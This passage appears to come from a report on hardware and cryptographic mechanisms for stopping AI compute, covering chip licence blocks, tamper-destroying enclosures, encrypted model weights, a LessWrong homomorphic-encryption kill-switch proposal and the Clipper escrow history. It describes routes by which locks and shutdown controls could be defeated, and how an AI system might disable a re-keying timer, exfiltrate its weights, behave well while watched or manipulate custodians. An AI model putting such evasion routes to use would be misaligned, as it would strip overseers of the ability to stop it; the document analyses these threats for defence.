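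This is a realistic worry, because manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off. Petrie would have auditors check the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path through the chip. Concentrating the blocks in parts that every calculation must use would also help, because nobody could then work around a dead one.

### A lock undone by its maker

Nvidia's RTX 3060 graphics card provides a real example of common-mode failure. Nvidia launched the card in early 2021, during a shortage, with a limit that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The company had promised a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card), according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. It also said that reverting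 to an older driver would not remove the limit.

About a month later, Nvidia released a test version of a new driver that left out part of the limiting code. Owners who installed it got full mining speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that the company had confirmed the mistake. Nobody had to break the handshake, because the faulty driver was Nvidia's own. A manufacturer can withdraw such a file from its website but can't retrieve copies already downloaded.

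AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* describes the limit as essentially a software lock, so the case is mainly evidence against locks of that kind. The firmware version of offline licensing could fail in the same way. Petrie's blocks are fixed circuits, so no update can remove them. The equivalent accident would be the authoriser signing a licence with far too large an allowance, which would affect only the blocks whose nonces that licence answered. The card was a consumer product that Nvidia was trying to keep from a particular group of buyers, so its failure is weak evidence of how a lock designed to resist a state would perform.

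Nvidia now opposes locks on its chips, and its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its own driver release shows how a manufacturer can be a single point of failure. Spreading the lock over thousands of blocks removes the single point of failure on the chip, but one error in the manufacturer's design process or with the authoriser's signing key can still affect every chip.

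### Mixing the designs

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. If five designs each had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all five had one would be 1 in 10 billion. But each design would need enough blocks to stop an attacker on its own. Suppose an attacker found flaws in four designs and had a 99% chance of beating each block of the fifth. With only 200 of those blocks, the chance of beating them all would be 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%. With 2,000, it would be about 2 in a billion.

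Each variant leaves out something that might fail. Random number generators are hard to check, and a bad one could repeat itself and make old licences valid again, so one variant counts its licences instead. It records each licence by permanently connecting an antifuse, a microscopic link that starts out open. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. But connecting them takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who could cut that off would stop the count.

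Besides the post-quantum and symmetric-key blocks, Petrie proposes a type that uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted factory, the block is programmed with 10,000 random bits and the authoriser receives a copy. To request a licence, the block sends 50 randomly chosen positions, and the licence consists of the 50 bits stored there. The block's security doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so a codebreaker has no algorithm to attack.

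Each licence reveals part of the secret, so Petrie makes these licences monthly. Daily licences would reveal up to 91,250 bits in five years, far more than the block has. Petrie allows for 100 licences over that time, which reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the other 25, which have 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block enforces a one-second delay per guess, trying them all takes a little over a year.

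That figure is rough. Requests vary, and a few would by chance cover mostly bits that the owner already knew. If half the secret had been revealed and the block made a new request after each wrong guess, this would shorten the average search to about three weeks. But randomly chosen positions overlap, so 100 licences would probably reveal nearer 3,900 bits than 5,000, and the average search would then take about two years. Either way, a correct guess yields only a month's allowance for one block, and the owner would have to repeat the search for hundreds of others.

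Each block holds a secret that a well-equipped laboratory might read. Reading it would open only that block, because every block has different bits, but the authoriser has to keep a copy of them all. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the copy would take up about 1.25 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone who copied that disk could license every block.

Even with mixed designs, the same company lays out all five types, and one factory makes them on the same piece of silicon. Mixing designs also increases the risk to honest owners, because a fault in any type can stop the chip. If each design has a 1% chance of a bug that wrongly halts it, five designs have a 4.9% chance of at least one such bug. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the testing they already use for other components, which is reasonable, but every extra design requires more testing.

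### Enclosures that destroy the chip

The other main approach protects a single lock with a strong physical enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme known as FlexHEG, in which the AI chip and its memory are sealed in an enclosure with a small secure processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and enforces the rules, including any licence. If sensors detect a break-in, the system wipes the secrets and permanently disables the chip.

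The sensors could measure the electrical properties of a mesh of fine wires in the enclosure wall, which change if somebody cuts or drills the mesh. They could instead measure radio waves reflecting around the inside of the enclosure. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. Petrie and Aarne want a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

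If the enclosure protects secret data, erasing the data is enough. If it protects a lock, the chip has to stop working before an attacker can reach the lock, and Petrie and Aarne describe three ways of doing this. Capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip. They would need no change to the chip's design and could be added to existing models. Millions of antifuses built into the chip could connect all at once and leave it permanently unusable, but designers would have to include them from the start. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive coating that burns through the circuits when a small current ignites it.

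A cheaper alternative, which needs no battery, is to use the enclosure as a physically unclonable function, an object whose tiny manufacturing variations generate a key. Opening the enclosure changes these variations, which destroys the key and makes anything encrypted with it unreadable. This disables the chip only if the encrypted data is something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. The common-mode problem then returns, because an attacker with one readable copy of the firmware could revive every chip, and Petrie and Aarne observe that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

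Sealing AI chips is also awkward in practice. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Sealing also makes repairs harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If technicians can't open an enclosure, the data centre has to put spare chips inside each one or replace the whole unit. False alarms would be expensive too. With 16,000 enclosures, even one false alarm per enclosure every thousand years would destroy 16 of them a year.

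Banks and governments have used sealed security modules for decades, so this approach has more of a track record than embedded blocks. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, that held the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard in April 2025. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protections work, which makes the track record harder to interpret. The devices are also small and use little power compared with an AI chip.

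The 2024 proposal aimed to resist attacks even by states, but a year later Petrie and Aarne concluded that states could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. A licensing scheme depends on that cost. If it is a million dollars a chip, a state might pay it to steal one valuable model but would hardly spend $10 billion to unlock 10,000 chips. If practice brings it down to a thousand dollars, the enclosure adds only a small expense.

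An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be easier to build, and it would be enough for a treaty under which states want to avoid being caught. But it can't stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught from disabling a shutdown lock, so key-based control needs the destructive version. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

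Embedded blocks and enclosures have opposite weaknesses, so they would work well together. Ansari notes that an enclosure concentrates the defence in one place, which engineers can make strong but which becomes a single point of failure. An attacker who got through the enclosure without setting off its sensors would still face thousands of small locks embedded in the chip. Petrie lists enclosures among the extra protections for the blocks.

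### Back doors from the factory

Neither approach helps if someone put a back door in the lock before the chip was sold. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be a particular problem for treaties, because the states that the lock restrains may insist on helping to design it. One state could steer the others towards an enclosure with a weakness that only that state's engineers knew about.

A saboteur could also use a back door against chips that have valid licences, either halting them outright or introducing small errors that spoil a training run without anyone realising why. Petrie and Aarne compare this danger to Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

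Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the design. If somebody has altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If every chip has been altered, a sample of one is enough. Recognising the alteration is harder, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a small change could be hidden among them. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a flaw in the approved design, since the chips would match it, so sampling is better at catching tampering by the factory than by the designer.

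Publishing the design would let outsiders look for deliberate flaws. This is easier with FlexHEG, whose secure processor is small and separate from the AI chip, than with security blocks spread across a chip whose design contains many trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three secure processors from different manufacturers and deciding by majority vote. A single compromised processor then couldn't release or halt the chip, provided the circuit that counts the votes has not been compromised too.

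Some researchers would rather not depend on a trusted chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Californian research institute MIRI, describes a system that combines tamper seals and keys in hardware with other layers of defence. These systems avoid most of the problems of a lock in enemy hands because they could only show that somebody had broken an agreement, not stop the machines.

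### When the attacker is software

An AI system that can attack only through software could not tamper with a lock that is built into the chip's circuits and has no software interface, even if a smuggler with a laboratory could.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) assume that nobody can alter the chip and study how to slow it down instead of switching it off. They simulated Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and restricted different parts of its memory system. Cutting the capacity of a shared on-chip memory to an eighth slowed the processing of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the same memory respond eight times more slowly had the reverse effect, slowing the writing by 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

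Slowing a suspicious system does less damage than shutting it down if the suspicion is wrong, so an operator could act on weaker evidence. People also get more time to investigate, but the system still runs at a fifth of its speed and remains dangerous. Like any stop command, a trigger from outside has to reach the chip, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI system or a hostile person might block it.

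## Encrypting a model and withholding its key

A developer can lock an AI model separately from the chips that run it. The model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. If the developer encrypts the file, anyone can copy it but only someone with the key can run the model. Chip makers and cloud companies built this kind of protection to stop data-centre staff from stealing models. As a by-product, it lets the key holder control when a model runs. The protection is already on sale, unlike the chip locks.

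### How a key server releases the key

A chip can't use encrypted weights directly, so the server has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing does this in a protected part of the server that the server's operator cannot read. On the main processor (CPU), the protected part is a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) can be attached to this virtual machine.

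Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how the key gets there. In outline:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, which lists the software, firmware and hardware settings that the owner accepts.
2. The data centre's operator starts a confidential virtual machine on one of its servers.
3. A verifier sends a new nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports on the CPU, the GPU and the program about to run, and ties them to the nonce.
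4. The verifier compares the reports with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, a key server sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The authoriser here is the model's owner, who can refuse the key by changing the policy. According to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a server whose key the owner has disabled should fail to decrypt the model at startup. Decryption should also fail if the key server breaks down. Because the system fails closed, an honest operator who has to restart during an outage can't run the model until the outage ends.

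The operator can't get around a refusal by declaring an emergency. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator relaunch the virtual machine to restore service, but relaunching gives no access to the key. If the relaunch changes a component that the reports cover, the key server withholds the key until somebody reviews and approves the change. Routine updates need the same approval, so an owner could stop a model after its next restart by leaving an update unapproved.

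In Nvidia's version for ordinary virtual machines, the owner loads the keys and the release policy onto a key server on the operator's premises. This suits a bank that wants to run somebody else's model without depending on an outside connection. The arrangement is weaker as a shutdown control, because the owner might need an outside connection to change the policy, and the operator could cut it. An authoriser who expects trouble from the operator would want the key server off the operator's premises.

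### Three generations of chips

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Large models need several GPUs, and since then Nvidia has mainly increased how many the protection covers. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that eight Hopper GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine but do not encrypt the data passing between them. Blackwell encrypts those links too. According to VentureBeat, Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends the encryption to a whole rack. VentureBeat's account relies largely on Nvidia's own claims.

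| System | GPUs under one protection | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

Protection slows the model down. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, reports that a Blackwell system produced between 1% and 7.5% less text with protection switched on. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, put the loss on Blackwell at 13% to 27%. They found that the GPU ran at nearly full speed and that the delay came from moving data between it and the virtual machine. Both sources have a commercial interest in the technology, since Nvidia sells the GPUs and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes software for confidential computing. A company might accept even the higher loss to protect an expensive model.

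### Whom the owner has to trust

Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University independently studied the H100 in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Much of the system is proprietary, so they modified the driver that connects the GPU to the operating system, the only part with open source code, and observed what passed through it. They inferred some of the rest from patents and talks.

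The H100's attestation depends on Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia burns an identity key into each chip, signs the certificates that authenticate it, publishes the approved firmware values, and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. An owner who checks an attestation report carefully must still trust Nvidia to have signed only good firmware, and must trust Intel or AMD for the CPU's half of the report.

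Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 does not encrypt the weights in the GPU's own memory. It relies on access controls to keep the rest of the server out. Nvidia excludes from its threat model an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the connections inside, because it considers this highly impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company's on-site staff, but not for a state that has seized the servers.

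To test the access controls, the researchers tried to read the GPU's control registers from outside the protected area. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not published their purpose. The researchers also found unencrypted information about the traffic between CPU and GPU, but not its contents. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a later presentation of the work, concludes that the system secures bulk data but "not always the context around it". None of this would let an operator run a model without its key. The findings concern the H100, and Nvidia may have changed some details in later chips.

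Forged attestation is a more serious problem for a shutdown control. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the CPU's attestation and pass Nvidia's checks while running a workload with no protection. An operator who did this could obtain the key from an unsuspecting owner, save the decrypted weights and keep using them after the owner withheld the key. Intel (2025) responded that it had already classed such physical attacks as out of scope.

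The weakness arises partly because attestation reports, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, contain no evidence that the building around the server is secure. The paper proposes combining the usual report with one signed by the cloud provider, so that the verifier can confirm the machine is in that provider's data centre. Chuang and colleagues also mention a stricter remedy, in which the owner releases keys only to particular CPUs known to be in secure places. Both remedies require trusting the company that runs the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

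### A model already in memory

Refusing a key does nothing to a model already in memory until its server restarts. Nvidia describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event".

How long a model keeps running once the owner disables its key depends on how often its servers restart. Suppose a company runs a model on many servers, each of which restarts at random about once every 30 days. About 79% of the servers will still be running a week after the key is disabled, and 37% after 30 days. An operator who wanted to keep the model running would avoid restarts, so more servers would stay up.

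Large training runs are more easily interrupted. Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, stopped about once every three hours. A server that had to reboot after a failure would need the key again, and the run might stall without it. But the other servers would still have the weights in memory, and an operator with spare machines already unlocked could keep the run going for longer.

An honest operator can stop a running model at once by shutting down the virtual machine or cutting the power. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this among the things that the protection does not prevent. Shutting down also makes what was in memory unreadable, because the keys that encrypt it exist only while the machine is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that tearing down the virtual machine or resetting the GPU destroys them. The operator then needs the owner's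 permission to restart, so the owner can keep the model stopped. If the operator refuses to cooperate, however, the owner has to wait for the model to stop.

Forced re-keying would shorten the time a model keeps running after a key is refused, by making the server obtain a new key at fixed intervals. The software in the virtual machine would have to erase the weights from memory whenever a new key failed to arrive, because a running model no longer uses the stored file and re-encrypting that file would not stop it. This would make the scheme a dead man's switch, with much the same timing as an expiring licence. If the interval were one day, the model would run for at most a day after a refusal, but a key server outage of more than a day would also erase the model from the memory of every server that relied on that key server.

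A developer could probably build this with existing products. The timer could be part of the program that the attestation report covers. If the operator removed it, the report would change and the key server would withhold the key. The developer could instead use the session keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Nvidia's software already replaces these keys when they have encrypted too many messages, and the two chips agree on new ones without outside approval. If each replacement needed the authoriser's approval, a refusal would cut the GPU off from its instructions, though the weights would stay in its memory until a reset.

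A software timer is a weak defence against an AI system that can attack the software around it. The attestation report describes the program at startup, not later changes, so a system that took control of its own virtual machine could disable the timer without affecting the report. Nvidia warns that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the application. Confidential computing also conceals the model's activity from the operator, whose monitoring is meant to exclude prompts and responses. If the model started copying its weights to an outside server, staff in the building might see only unusual network traffic. A licence lock built into the chip would not depend on the virtual machine as the timer does.

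### Copies in the clear

This assumes that no unencrypted copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Nvidia ran its speed tests on Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba has published openly. At one byte per parameter, the tested version takes up about 400 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under an hour.

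A developer who publishes unencrypted weights has no key to withhold, because running them doesn't require one. If Alibaba wanted to withdraw a model it had published this way, it could delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it could not find the copies on private disks or show that none were left. Encrypting the next version would not affect the old one, and people who had the old one could train it further. A leak or theft has the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know about it.

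Changing the key doesn't undo a leak either. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells model owners to retire old keys when they introduce new ones, which stops the key server from issuing the old keys. Someone who has already saved both the old encrypted file and its key can still decrypt it. Once an unlocked copy is circulating, the only ways left to stop it are to lock or seize the chips that run it.

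### Running a model without decrypting it

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes never decrypting the weights, even while the model runs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposal relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without the key.

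A toy version that encrypts single bits shows how this is possible. The key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, the key's owner adds a small even number and a multiple of the key, for example 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. Another 1 might become 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 101. An odd remainder means the bit is 1, and an even remainder means it is 0. The remainders here are 7 and 5, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

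Someone without the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers, which gives 364,544, without finding out what the original numbers were. When the owner divides the product by 101, the remainder is 35. That is odd, so the answer is 1, as it should be for 1 × 1.

The remainder, or noise, grew from 7 and 5 to 35. If that person multiplies by 712 again, it grows to 175, which is more than the key. Dividing by 101 now leaves 74, an even number, so the owner would wrongly read the answer as 0. Practical schemes use much larger numbers, which allows more steps. To continue indefinitely, they have to reduce the noise by refreshing the encrypted data, and each refresh is itself a long encrypted calculation. A large language model takes so much computation to run this way because it performs billions of multiplications for every word it generates.

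The proposal also uses indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. Suppose one program squares *x* + 1 and another of the same length calculates *x*² + 2*x* + 1, which always gives the same answer. If someone applies indistinguishability obfuscation to one of them, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can tell which one it was. The formal definition requires this for every pair of programs that have the same length and give the same output for every input.

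The developers would train and run the model under homomorphic encryption from the start. They would split the key into shares, give them secretly to a varied group of custodians, and require a quorum of shares to use the key. An obfuscated program would combine the shares, encrypt each message to the model and decrypt each reply, so that no person ever saw the whole key. The custodians would watch the messages and, if they saw bad behaviour, destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible.

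The servers could keep calculating after that, because homomorphic calculation does not need the key. But nobody could give the model a readable message or read its output. The post expresses the hope that this would leave the system "unable to legibly understand or manipulate the world".

The definition of obfuscation guarantees only that nobody can tell two equivalent programs apart, but this design needs a key inside the program to stay secret. Cryptographers have designs that keep such a key secret, but each requires its own proof. Because an obfuscated program is a file, somebody could also keep a copy of it with a recording of the custodians' messages, then replay the recording after the custodians had destroyed their shares. To prevent this, the custodians would have to tie each approval to one particular message, for the same reason that a chip licence needs a nonce.

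### Objections and replies

One commenter replied that the people who read the decrypted output are a weaker point than the cryptography. They are supposed to notice bad behaviour, but an AI system could use that output to manipulate them. The commenter added that people had dismissed worries about language models because the models could not act on their own, and then promptly connected the models to software that let them act.

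The author agreed that people are the weakest link and that the scheme does nothing about it. This is a large concession, since the custodians must judge when to shut the system down. A system that behaved well while they were watching, or whose harmful advice looked helpful, would keep its key. Encryption does limit the system to the channel the custodians are watching, which would make it harder for the system to escape by attacking other computers on the network. The author claims only a marginal improvement over a physical switch, along with better protection against theft.

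Another critic called the scheme clever but argued that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys given to several people, would do nearly the same job. The critic thought the weaknesses lay elsewhere. The AI system might exploit a flaw in the hardware or software, threaten the key holders, or persuade everyone that it was benevolent until they depended on it. It might also persuade an employee to pass its source code to people who would not encrypt it, or persuade a rival company to steal it.

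The author has a good answer to the problem of theft. A physical switch doesn't stop someone who breaks into the server room from taking a working model, but stolen encrypted weights are useless without the key. Key holders also reveal who they are when they come to use a physical switch, which makes them easier to threaten next time. The author says developers could use both, and that having a switch is no reason to leave the weights unprotected.

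The reply about source code is weaker. The author says that sharing the code would not matter because the weights work only with encrypted data. That is true of the existing weights, but a rival with the code and enough computing power could train a new model without encryption, which the key would not control. The author also says that hardware flaws are a problem for any control scheme, which is correct but doesn't make this one safer.

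One commenter asked whether developers could nest several encryption schemes, so that a system that broke the inner one would still be trapped. The commenter doubted that this would help much, because a cautious system would look for ways to break all the practical schemes before it tried to break any of them. One limitation the author lists is that nobody knows how intelligent a system has to be to break the encryption.

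The most immediate obstacle is the extra computation, which the author concedes would make the system uncompetitive. The post does not estimate the slowdown. If homomorphic encryption made a model a thousand times slower, one that normally writes 50 words a second would need 20 seconds for each word, and a three-month training run would take 250 years. If it made the model a million times slower, each word would take more than five hours. Sending every message through a quorum of custodians would add further delay. Confidential computing also makes stolen files useless and reduces throughput by between 1% and 27%, but it leaves the weights unencrypted inside the chip while the model runs. Homomorphic encryption would mainly add protection for the weights during that time, and few developers would accept even a hundredfold slowdown to get it.

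### Pausing a model and destroying it

An authoriser who withholds a key can release it later, so if the alarm was false, the owner loses only the time the model was out of use. Nvidia's instructions for the "emergency disablement" of key release treat it as a pause, and require a record of who ordered it, why, and the process for approving recovery.

If every copy of the key is destroyed and nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, the developer can't recover the model, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Custodians would hesitate to destroy something that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a system that was good at making excuses could exploit that hesitation. Custodians would probably act sooner if they were allowed to withhold their shares first and investigate. The LessWrong post proposes destroying the key without this first step, although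 its custodians could pause the system by declining to take part.

Pausing a model by withholding its key leaves the danger in place, because someone could trick or pressure the authoriser into releasing the key, or steal it. Destroying every copy of the key removes those risks, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of an ordinary key. Keys made of quantum states are meant to solve this problem. Even after the key is destroyed, a developer who still has the training data and code can train a similar model under a new key.

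## Escrow, custody and shared control of the keys

Licences, stop commands and encrypted models all require someone to keep a private key for years without losing, leaking or misusing it. In the 1990s the US government proposed to hold the keys to encrypted telephones, and engineers still judge proposals for third-party keys against that attempt.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with no back door. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded AT&T to use a new chip from the National Security Agency (NSA) instead, and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the redesigned devices at over $1,000 each. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993 and made it a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.

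Two Clipper telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key for each call. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

- the session key, encrypted with a unit key that belonged to that chip alone (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, a number calculated partly from the session key so that the receiving chip could recognise a bad field (16 bits)

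The chip encrypted the whole block with a family key, which was the same in every chip. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a field with a correct checksum. Police who intercepted a call could read the chip's serial number with the family key, obtain the unit key for that chip and use it to recover the session key.

A unit key could decrypt every call made on its telephone, so the government split each key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury. The two parts combine by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two strings of bits differ and 0 where they match. If one agency holds 0110 and the other holds 1101, the key is 1011. Someone who steals only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because any of the 16 possible keys could result, depending on the other part.

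Denning and Smid describe the precautions in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme at NIST and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Officers from both agencies had to be in the secure room while a machine programmed the chips, about 120 an hour, and if one officer stepped out, everyone had to leave. The machine made four copies of each agency's parts on floppy disks. Two copies went into a main safe and two into a backup, and each safe needed two people to open it. For a wiretap, two officers from each agency would carry disks to the police, and a special computer would combine the parts without displaying the key. The government planned to automate this procedure so that police could be listening within two hours of a valid request.

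### A checksum that was too short

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reported a way to use the encryption without letting police decrypt the messages. Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and had obtained an NSA plug-in card with a more advanced version of the chip. A sender could replace the field that gave police the session key with a random 128-bit string, which had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the 16-bit checksum. The sender could test guesses on their own card until one passed. Each guess took 38 milliseconds, so a search took 42 minutes on average. The recipient's card would accept the fake field, but police who decrypted it would find a meaningless serial number and session key.

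A 42-minute wait would be too long for starting a telephone call but would matter less for email or stored files, and 60 cards working together would cut it to under 45 seconds. Two users who cooperated didn't need to search, because the sender could leave out the field and the recipient's card could generate one and load it into itself.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the forgery did not expose anyone's calls, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a different encryption device. Both points were correct, but the second was also an argument against Clipper, because it meant that criminals had no reason to buy a Clipper device.

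Both repairs had drawbacks. Denning and Smid expected production cards to count bad fields and pause or lock up after too many. Blaze warned that an enemy could then disable somebody's card by injecting noise into the line. A checksum of 32 or 64 bits would have made guessing much harder, but it would not fit in the field, and lengthening the field would have meant redesigning many of the components.

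Nobody could forge a chip licence by guessing its digital signature, but Blaze's explanation of the weakness still applies. He traced it to an attempt to guarantee access for a wiretapper who was not a party to the call and could do little once the chips were on sale. An exporter who relies on a fixed limit inside a chip has the same problem, which an expiring licence avoids.

Blaze does not think his discovery caused Clipper to fail. The growing database of keys would have been an attractive target, and the scheme needed special hardware while software could encrypt calls almost for free. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it. The government's leverage came from export rules, which it relaxed around the end of the decade so that companies could sell strong encryption abroad without escrow.

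### The case against escrow

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, a group of prominent cryptographers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) argued that the problems with key escrow came from governments' requirements and that a better chip would not fix them. Every such system, they said, needs a highly sensitive key, or collection of keys, that stays secure for years and is always available. It must also give police access without the owner's knowledge, so the person most likely to notice misuse cannot watch for it.

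Escrow also preserves secrets that would otherwise be deleted. Two telephones can agree on a key for one call and delete it afterwards, so that someone who breaks into them later cannot decrypt the call. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Escrow requires keeping something that can recover the old key, and a thief might find it. An attacker could also record the encrypted data and its escrow package now and decrypt both later with a quantum computer, as Princeton University CITP's *Implications of Quantum Computing for Encryption Policy* (2019) points out.

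Key holders must also verify who is requesting a key. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies could have sent requests, and the rules at the time required an answer within two hours, day or night. Abelson and colleagues thought mistakes were inevitable at that speed. They also noted that someone could steal a police officer's signing key and use it to request other people's keys. Splitting each key between agents, as Clipper did, would at least double the agents' costs, and the system for quickly reassembling the parts would become a new target.

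Most of the group returned to the subject after the head of the FBI and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted messages. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) observed that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but that the demand for rapid access made both impractical. They also gave examples of outsiders exploiting access systems. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used a lawful wiretapping feature in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

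The 2015 report describes jurisdiction as perhaps the greatest obstacle. German and French companies might refuse a system that gave the US government access to their data. For messages between the United States and China, somebody would have to decide whether both governments would hold keys and whether either could use its keys without the other's consent.

### How much of the case applies to licences

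Supporters of chip licensing can reply that their authoriser holds a signing key, which cannot decrypt anything. The cryptographers drew the same distinction between escrow agents and certification authorities, which vouch for the owners of public keys. A certification authority also guards a valuable signing key, but a thief could directly use it only to forge certificates, whereas theft from an escrow agent could expose every user's secrets. Licensing also does not need to be secret, because the chip's owner requests each licence.

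This reply is mostly right about privacy, since the authoriser learns roughly how many chips a customer runs and when, but not what they are computing. However, it does not cover encrypted models, because the key to a model is a decryption key. If a law required developers to deposit such keys with a regulator, nearly all of the 1997 argument would apply.

The objections about custody are just as serious for licences. One signing key might control a million chips, so it would be well worth stealing, and it is hard to keep offline because the authoriser has to use it every day. Governments would argue over who held it, as they would have argued over escrowed keys. Nvidia's comparison of chip kill switches with Clipper is fair on custody, though weak on privacy.

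A lost licensing key is also harder to replace than an ordinary signing key. Abelson and colleagues saw no need to recover a lost signing key, because its owner could revoke it and issue a new one. That doesn't work if a manufacturer has wired the matching public key into a million chips. The authoriser therefore needs backups, each of which somebody might steal.

### Losing a key and having it stolen

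The effect of either accident depends on the design.

| Design | Every copy of the key is lost | Somebody steals the key |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Every chip stops when its allowance runs out | The thief can license every chip |
| Stop command | Nobody can order a stop | The thief can stop any chip within reach of a message |
| Encrypted model | No server can load the model after a restart | Anyone with the key and the encrypted file can run the model on any suitable computer |

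With expiring licences, losing the key mainly harms honest owners. If licences last seven days, the authoriser has at most a week to restore a backup before all the chips have stopped. Without a backup, a million chips at $30,000 each would become $30 billion of useless equipment. With stop commands, losing the key harms nobody until someone needs to stop a machine, and the authoriser may not discover the loss until then. An operator should therefore send test commands periodically.

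Theft of a licensing authority's key could go unnoticed for much longer, because a chip that accepts a forged licence reports nothing and its owner has no reason to complain. The best clue might be a customer who has stopped applying for licences but still uses a lot of electricity. Theft of a stop key would probably be discovered the first time the thief used it, because machines would halt without explanation. But the halt might already have caused harm by then, for example if the machines ran a hospital.

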